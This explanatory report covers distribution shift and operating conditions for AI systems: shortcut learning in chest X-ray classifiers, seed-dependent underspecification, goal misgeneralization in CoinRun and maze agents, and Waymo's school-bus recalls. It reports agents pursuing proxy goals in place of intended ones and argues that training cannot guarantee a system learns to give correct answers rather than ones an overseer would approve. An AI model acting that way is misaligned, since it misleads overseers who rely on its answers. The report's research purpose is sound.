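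Every image in these experiments met the condition "frontal chest X-ray". Narrowing the condition to "frontal chest X-ray from Mount Sinai" would not solve the problem, because a network could also distinguish that hospital's inpatient wards from its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one of the scanners stored its images with black and white reversed.

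### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset these groups had used. It combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease. Any difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted whether a patient had COVID-19.

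Models trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others gave a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The researchers altered individual X-rays to see what the models relied on. Swapping the left–right markers between one positive and one negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to appear in that position.

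DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the models had learned real signs of disease that the Spanish labels didn't reflect, since a patient can test positive for the virus and have normal-looking lungs. They counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained. Simpler models showed the same drop.

They also found that some shortcuts work at both sets of hospitals. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data as well, so a model that used positioning would pass part of the external test for the wrong reason. A good result at one new hospital is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a third hospital may position its patients differently.

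Better data collection can remove some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. Both were present in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the Spanish project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues with COVID-19 images. Their models also lost accuracy after training on those images, so passing the two tests doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

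Transfer between hospitals has remained difficult in recent work. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes networks that first learned general features from unlabelled X-rays from two sources, and then had to detect pneumonia in images from a third. Pretraining on two sources raised the AUC at the third by about 0.095. A further step trained the network to discard information about each image's source. This made the source harder to identify but improved pneumonia detection under only some of the shifts. Hospital-specific information does harm only when the model relies on it for the diagnosis, so removing it need not help.

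*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a trial protocol from 2026, reports an external test on 1,092 X-rays. The AUC ranged from 0.81 for atelectasis (loss of air from part of the lung) to 0.96 for pneumothorax (lung collapse caused by air outside the lung). The protocol acknowledges a gap between internal and external results and calls for data from more institutions. Even with an AUC as good as 0.96, a classifier can have a serious weakness in detecting pneumothorax that the single figure doesn't show.

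### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked the drains in all the pneumothorax test images and found them in 80%. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

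The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. An AUC for a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts, provided that all the comparisons use the same healthy images. With drains in 80% of cases, that gives

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91.

In an emergency department where nobody has had treatment yet, it would be 0.77. (The paper's own overall figure is 0.87, so the comparisons may have differed in some way.)

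The counterpart to an ODD for a medical device is its intended use, which the manufacturer must state. It covers what the device detects, in which patients, from what kind of image and for which users. An invented example is "to help radiologists detect pneumothorax in frontal chest X-rays of adults". Adults in the NIH test set and adults in the emergency department both satisfy it, but the share of patients with drains can vary, like any other part of Q(u|z).

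An intended-use statement of this kind is less precise than an ODD, for which ISO's scheme requires measurable limits and a fallback when the vehicle crosses them. But it can be more informative, because an ODD lists where a system may operate, while an intended-use statement also gives the purpose. If the manufacturer had written "to detect pneumothorax that needs treatment", anyone planning the test would have had a reason to separate treated patients from untreated ones. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, notes that current reporting guidelines require a clear account of the conditions under which an accuracy claim applies. Such an account helps here only if it mentions treatment.

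Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing subgroups in advance. For a network that detects hip fractures, a radiologist labelled each fracture by location and appearance. The network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones (38 cases) and 91.1% of those in one less common location (81 cases). Professional bodies could agree on lists like this and require results for each entry. But such a list includes only the subgroups people think of, labelling every subgroup takes a lot of time, and a new treatment that looks different on an X-ray can make the list outdated.

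### Whether anyone could have listed the variables

These failures involve variables that developers could have found with very different amounts of effort.

| Variable | What was available at the time | Reason to suspect it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, department | Recorded, but the models' developers made no allowance for it | Disease rates differed widely |
| Make of scanner | Known to the hospital, but overlooked by the researchers | Scanners produce visibly different images |
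| Chest drain | Visible in the image, but not recorded | Drains are the usual treatment |
| Left–right markers, positioning | Visible in the image, but not recorded | Earlier pneumonia models had used markers |
| Bias in selection frequency | Hidden in the measurements | None that the dataset's makers recognised |

Recorded variables are the easiest to deal with. Zech and colleagues needed only the hospital labels to balance the pneumonia rates, which brought the mixed test score into line with the score in Indiana. But recording a variable is of little use if it coincides with the diagnosis. In the COVID-19 data, every image from one source was positive and every image from the other was negative, so comparing environments, as the methods for the coloured digits do, can't separate disease from source.

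Chest drains are also easy to measure once someone decides to do so. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector for the NIH images that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. It found every drain in its test set and was right on 97.1% of the images. People without medical expertise had made the training labels, marking drains in 3,709 of the pneumothorax images, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026). Results were weaker on CheXpert, another large collection without its own drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.84 for a drain detector tested on only 60 CheXpert images. Its developers kept only the images on which the detector was most confident, which is reasonable in an experiment, but a hospital can't discard patients whose drains are hard to see.

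Researchers had also been warned about the drains. Zech and colleagues mentioned them in 2018 and cited a blog post about them from the year before, but drains were not added to the records of a dataset that many groups were already using. Other properties of an image, such as slight differences in processing, may affect a model but have no name in a hospital's records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticises the usual practice of breaking down results by recorded categories because it misses such properties. Automated search can be used to look for weak groups without these categories.

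### Models that differ only in their random seed

The failures described so far came from changes in the images or patients, but training itself also introduces variation. A number called the seed determines the random weights a network starts with. Developers usually treat the seed as unimportant because models trained with different seeds score almost the same on the ordinary test.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from the same pretrained network, varying only the random elements of the final stage of training. They tested all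 the copies on distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
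| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would differ by about half a point on the ordinary test and by about 11 points on pixelated images. Scores on the ordinary test barely predicted which copies would score higher on the distorted images.

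In an underspecified task, several ways of recognising the object fit the training data equally well, and the seed helps determine which one the network learns. In the digits task, by contrast, following the spurious feature, colour, was the best way to fit the training data, so every copy should learn to do that and fail in the same way.

Medical models showed the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, using retinal photographs from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies' AUCs varied more than on the standard test set, and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on each of the four familiar cameras differed markedly in reliability on the new one. Copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more in accuracy on one skin type than chance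 would readily explain (p = 0.03), although the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

A list of operating conditions therefore applies only to the trained model it was written for. In the first section's formulas, ℓ(z,u) is the failure rate of a particular model, and training with another seed gives a different ℓ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retinal classifier fails on 5% of images from familiar cameras and 6% from a new one. Its developer reasonably adds the new camera to the permitted conditions. The developer later retrains the classifier, and it now fails on 5% of images from the familiar cameras and 15% from the added camera. The ordinary test uses only the familiar cameras, so it shows no change.

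One can reply that the copies were much more alike than different. Heavy pixelation lowered the ResNets' average accuracy by 56 points, so an ODD that excludes it would be right for all 50 copies. Their accuracies on ObjectNet were nearly identical. Retraining matters most for conditions that a model barely passes and for rare conditions that make up a small part of the test. The retinal and skin results also come from ten copies each, and the fifth camera supplied only 287 images.

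Differences between copies can also be useful. A developer could train several copies and keep the one that does best under stress tests, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy. But each stress test covers a condition that someone has already named. Developers can compare the copies' answers without naming conditions or knowing the correct answers. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 9.4% of ImageNet photographs of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and on 25.3% of the images in ObjectNet itself. A similar rise in disagreement at a new hospital would be a reason to investigate. However, the comparison would not reveal a shortcut that all the copies share, such as a reliance on chest drains, which networks trained on the NIH images might have in common.

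After retraining, a developer has to repeat the tests that justified each condition. For ACAS Xu, a verifier can recheck most of the properties within two minutes each. For the retinal classifier, the developer has to collect labelled photographs from every permitted camera and run the new version on them. In the chest X-ray trial, the models are kept locked, which postpones the retesting.

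## CoinRun: an agent that kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on chest drains only gives a wrong answer, but a system that takes many actions in a row can use the skills it learned in training to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen.

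In each level, the character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. A program generates as many new levels as needed. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. Only the coin earns a reward.

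### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same.

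In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that reached either one got the full reward. Only the test levels had the coin somewhere else.

The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because a character that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

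It is less clear whether the coin influenced the agents at all. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often than that. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

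Langosco and colleagues also examined what their agent had learned instead. The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one the character could pass through, the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and it did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward.

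### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random positions in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level could collect them anywhere in a level.

Two per cent is not a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese it had to find was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

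Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their company's proprietary method, ACE, collected images from 50 levels with moved coins and constructed two candidate goals that fitted the training data, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person then chose between them from two pictures. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. Without the person's choice, an agent trained on the average of the two goals collected 65.42%. The choice served much the same purpose as the single labelled even point that reveals which of two possible worlds is real. But ACE needed images of levels where the coin had already moved, and its best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

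### Mazes, monsters and a bad guide

The other experiments changed different things between training and testing.

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Line maze | A yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |
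| Monster Gridworld | Games of 25 steps | Games of 200 steps | Went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone |
| Coloured spheres | A guide that knows the right order | A guide that uses a wrong order | Followed the guide |

Langosco and colleagues ran the first three experiments. In the line maze, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials where the red line blocked its way. Whether this counts as pursuing the wrong goal depends on what the designers meant, since finding the line and finding the yellow thing had always earned the same reward. In the keys-and-chests task, the first section's example of a wrong goal, the agent sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

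The last two examples come from Shah and colleagues. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield destroys one monster, so the best plan is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples. Some agents were trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

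An operator could have prevented the failure with a simple operating condition, a limit of 25 steps per game. But the length of the game mattered only because it gave the agents time to remove the monsters. A faster agent might remove them within 25 steps and so create the unfamiliar situation without violating the condition.

The coloured-spheres agent has to visit several spheres in an order it does not know at first. In training, it often had a partner that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, losing points at each wrong sphere, although its inputs included these losses. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost few points, so in this task the competent failure did more damage than the incompetent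 one.

### Whether an ODD could have caught it

An ODD could easily have excluded the moved coin. The 2018 description of the game already says that the coin lies at the end of the level, and operating conditions that included this would have excluded every test level. The description "computer-generated levels with one coin and several obstacles" also fits all the training levels, but it would have allowed the test levels too.

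Coin position is also easy to measure, and a short script could have confirmed that it never varied in training. But many other things never varied either. The character always started at the left, there was always exactly one coin, and the coin always had a wall behind it. Shah and colleagues call these fixed features. Their hypothetical example is an assistant that learns to arrange a person's meetings in restaurants before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps doing so during the pandemic. Few people would have listed "no pandemic" as an operating condition. An ODD that listed every fixed feature would permit little except copies of the training data.

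One way to shorten the list is to ask which other goals would have earned the same reward. For CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" are easy to think of. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such a substitute when it is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Keys, for instance, are a more frequent sign of progress than opened chests. In more complex tasks, though, the substitutes may be much harder to think of.

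Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they already suspected this kind of failure, just as they had when they changed the ratio of keys to chests. CoinRun's designers had less reason to think of it, since they drew their training and test levels from the same generator.

The moved coin is a covariate shift. Unlike the interleaved points, it is plainly visible in the inputs, but comparing training and test screens would not show that the move mattered.

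### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the kind of shift that exposes a wrong goal. It sorts levels by whether the intended goal and a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level, require different actions.

- In a non-distinguishing level, every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal.
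- In a distinguishing level, some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, C.

A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in use. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over the training levels, so it puts little pressure on an agent to correct a mistake that matters only in rare levels. As an invented example, suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and running to the end loses 0.4 whenever the coin has moved. If the coin moves in 1% of training levels, the average loss is only 0.004, and training may well stop before removing it. The average loss rises to 0.4 if the coin moves in every level after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version for rewards scaled to lie between 0 and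 1. If α is no larger than ε, some agent comes within ε of the best possible training reward, yet pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short on the intended goal.

Their remedy is to train on regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

regret in a level = best possible reward − agent's reward.

A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is large, and the agent trains on those. The aim, called minimax regret, is to make the largest regret as small as possible. The ideal value is 0, which an agent reaches by performing as well as it can in every level. If training gets within ε of that, the regret is at most ε in each level and therefore in any mix of levels. Like the proofs for ACAS Xu, this bound holds regardless of how often each situation occurs.

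This guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, that the agent can train in them, and that the reward there is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how far existing methods fall short of it in three simple mazes. One had cheese usually in a corner, one had cheese usually on a dish, and one had keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

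Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. The most advanced method, which also makes small random changes to difficult levels, succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero. But this required a separate program to calculate the best possible reward in each level. When the method instead estimated that reward from the agent's own best scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys task, where high scores were hard to reach by chance.

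When the training levels included no distinguishing ones, the method still worked if its random changes could create them, for example by moving the cheese. The engineers need not know that the cheese's position matters, but their simulator must be able to change it. This may be the most useful result here for someone writing an ODD, because people can usually list what might vary more easily than they can predict what will cause a failure.

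### When no training level separates the goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider the case where α is exactly 0 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both goals under every training condition. CoinRun is ambiguous between "get the coin" and "reach the end" when the coin is always at the end.

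If the training method can produce any agent that behaves optimally in training, it can produce one that pursues the second goal, because that agent's training behaviour is perfect. The method may therefore produce an agent that fails under a new condition where the two goals require very different behaviour, however good the feedback was during training.

They apply this to honesty. A system could be trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with an engineer marking its answers. The engineer marks every training example correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. Giving the right answer and giving the answer the engineer would approve earn identical marks in training, so training that depends only on the system's answers cannot guarantee that it learns to give the right answer.

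The theorem proves that a wrong goal is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. Its conclusion that training "may" produce the wrong agent follows from the premise that training may produce any agent that does perfectly in training. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran to the right with every seed they tried, although going for the coin would have earned the same reward in training. If they had all gone for the coin, the theorem would still be true, but CoinRun would not be cited as a warning.

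The theorem also doesn't cover some failures that researchers have observed. In Monster Gridworld, the 25-step games contained some evidence against always preferring shields, since only apples earned points, but the two goals required nearly the same behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about rare levels fits that case better.

### Predicting which goal an agent will keep

If training favours some goals over others, researchers can study which ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

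The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without other objects in the maze, Brown and Young scored each object from some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure does not measure how well one can predict the agents' preferences from their training.

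Brown and Young built a small model that gives each colour and shape a value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a target. For illustration, we assume that the target is 4 and that the values of all the object's features rise at the same rate.

| After training on | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
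| A red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A red cross, then a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After both stages, this agent should still prefer the red cross about 73% of the time, although it last trained on the black one. Black also ends up with a lower value than it would have had without the first stage, because "cross" already supplied half of the target. Brown and Young saw both effects in their real agents, where values from the first stage persisted and a feature common to both stages limited the learning of new ones.

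The full model also allows agents to learn some features faster than others, and it predicted the agents' choices better than the simpler alternatives tested. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still made useful predictions for agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

Engineers could use such a model to decide which variables to include in an ODD, but for now it covers one type of network in one type of maze. Its findings may not hold even for similar tasks. Shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, favouring colour. Someone also has to name the features in advance, and Brown and Young needed the choices of many trained agents in unfamiliar mazes to fit the model.

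### Asking a mentor for help

An operator who can't predict the wrong goal might still catch it in use by having the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, and it chose the first agent's next action whenever the first agent asked for help.

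They first had the agent ask whenever it was unusually uncertain about which action to take. This improved its results, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when the coin first came into view.

Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual inputs, applying it either to the screen image or to the agent's internal representation of the screen. Using the internal representation worked better, but no better than asking for help at random moments. Random requests clearly beat requests based on the agent's uncertainty about actions. The researchers suspect this is because the random requests were spread over the whole level, so some help came early enough.

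To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the moved-coin levels to decide when it should ask for help. The program that received the screen image triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and in none when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation triggered them in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the representation probably does not include the coin. The agent could collect the coin without recognising it as long as the coin was always at the end of the level.

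This evidence is indirect and comes from one game, but it points to a weakness in any fallback that relies on the system's own uncertainty. Training may have left out the very variable that has changed. An ordinary check on the coin's position would have caught the shift at once, if somebody had thought to list it. (Monitors that watch a system's inputs for anything unusual raise wider questions of their own.)

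### How strong the evidence is

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be weak. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations, often with crude differences between training and testing, and none had caused harm. Hadshar also objected that experimenters see only what an agent does, so they can't tell whether it has learned a goal or merely a rule of thumb. A wrong goal can also be hard to distinguish from incompetence, since a classifier that has learned to detect the rulers in photographs of tumours is simply bad at detecting tumours.

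Shah and colleagues largely concede the point about demonstrations. They designed many of their examples to fail, and they say such examples are weak evidence of how often failures occur. The coloured-spheres agent is a partial exception because other researchers had built it for a different purpose, though someone still had to give it a bad guide. Language models whose behaviour depends on a label or a date provide separate evidence.

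One reply to the objection about the word "goal" is that Shah and colleagues use it only for behaviour. In their sense, an agent has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whatever happens inside it. Hadshar accepts that this may be enough, since a capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. This behavioural definition is enough for an ODD, which has to prevent the failure whatever its inner cause.

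But in this broad sense, "wrong goal" means little more than "spurious feature". Shah and colleagues also include the pneumonia classifiers that relied on the hospital, and say that one can interpret the classifiers' goal as detecting the hospital. There is plenty of evidence for wrong goals if such cases count.

Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test. They ask whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent was heading for some destination or if it was following fixed reactions to what was in front of it. On paths they constructed in a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong destination was goal-directed, and about 7% for a memorised route that had broken down. The calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun. The definition also requires the agent to earn a low reward during testing, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*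 (2026) points out that it never specifies what counts as low.

The wall experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent with a habit of moving right would also have gone through the wall every time. The orderly choices in Brown and Young's mazes are better evidence of something like a goal, because a single set of scores calculated from some choices also predicted others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that finds cheese in mazes. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and they could redirect the agent by changing a single value. But they describe the network as having several context-dependent goals that overlap inside it, so "the wrong goal", in the singular, may be too simple.

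Running to the end of the level earned the full reward in every training level, so the agent did not learn to do it spontaneously. *Institutional AI* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes this research as the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a more modest claim, using the coin experiment to illustrate how a model can generalise incorrectly from its training data.

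Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of fixed features cause this kind of failure when varied. If the fraction is small, a short list of conditions might cover most of the danger. The experiments described here cannot be used to estimate this fraction, because researchers mostly varied features they already suspected.

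## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the experiments with games, researchers chose which feature to vary. On public roads, traffic, weather and software change without any experimenter's plan, and US manufacturers must tell the government about safety defects. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. (A recall of this kind is a formal report of a defect and its remedy. The cars usually get new software and stay on the road.)

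### Where the cars may drive

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on SAE's scale. A Level 4 car does all the driving, with no person ready to take over, but only in particular areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

Waymo's operating areas are cities. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) counts 15 and describes how Waymo adds more, with closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads. In *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Aguilar Prieto (2026) gives 13. Until November 2026, the cars could use freeways in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo also limits driving in bad weather, and tightened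 those limits in April 2026. Two school districts have asked it to limit its hours as well.

A list of observable operating conditions could also include a stopped school bus. ISO's scheme includes other road users, and flashing red lights or an extended stop arm would serve as the objective measure it requires.

### A feature for keeping out of the way

In Texas, drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's first publicised failure to do so was in Atlanta, Georgia, on 22 September 2025. A Waymo with no safety operator on board reached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm.

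NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo dates its first known case to the same day as the Atlanta incident. In October its engineers found a cause while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 related citations, from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

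The recall form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), contains Waymo's explanation. Its software includes features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features led to the fault as follows:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. The software judged that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
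3. It moved the car on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The features existed before the fault, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and the system then sometimes inferred that it was blocking a priority vehicle.

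Waymo's designers deliberately gave the car the aim of keeping out of the way, so the Atlanta case is not goal misgeneralization, even though the car drove round the bus quite skilfully. The mistake was to let that aim override the duty to stay stopped, and the correction reverses that priority. Waymo does not say whether the prediction method was learned, and it does not attribute the fault to any change in the roads or the buses. In the first section's notation, the release changed ℓ, the failure rate in given conditions, much as retraining did for the retinal classifier, so comparing traffic in August with traffic in September could not have revealed the fault.

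Listing "stopped school bus" as a condition might still have helped, because developers can turn each listed condition into a test and repeat it before every release. A stopped-school-bus test would have had a fair chance of catching the August change.

### Incidents after the correction

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by the time Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. By 23 January 2026 the district had counted 23, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

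The NTSB has described one of these later incidents in detail. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus was picking up students on a street in Austin with a 35 mph limit. It was daylight, the sky was clear and the road was dry. A Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a human assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting, but there were no collisions.

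This car was well inside its operating domain by any ordinary list of conditions. It stopped and consulted a person, which is much of what a safety argument based on an ODD requires at a boundary, but the person gave the wrong answer. This failure differs from the one in the recall, and new priorities in the software would not have prevented it. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released this account in March.

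On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, notes that NHTSA marked both the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential.

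NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the correction is weak evidence about how well it worked, because the total is unknown and the period after the correction was much longer than the period before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the ten months after. Sixty per cent would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. The finding does show that the incidents didn't stop in November 2025. Waymo says it has made significant improvements since then and has received no citations since March.

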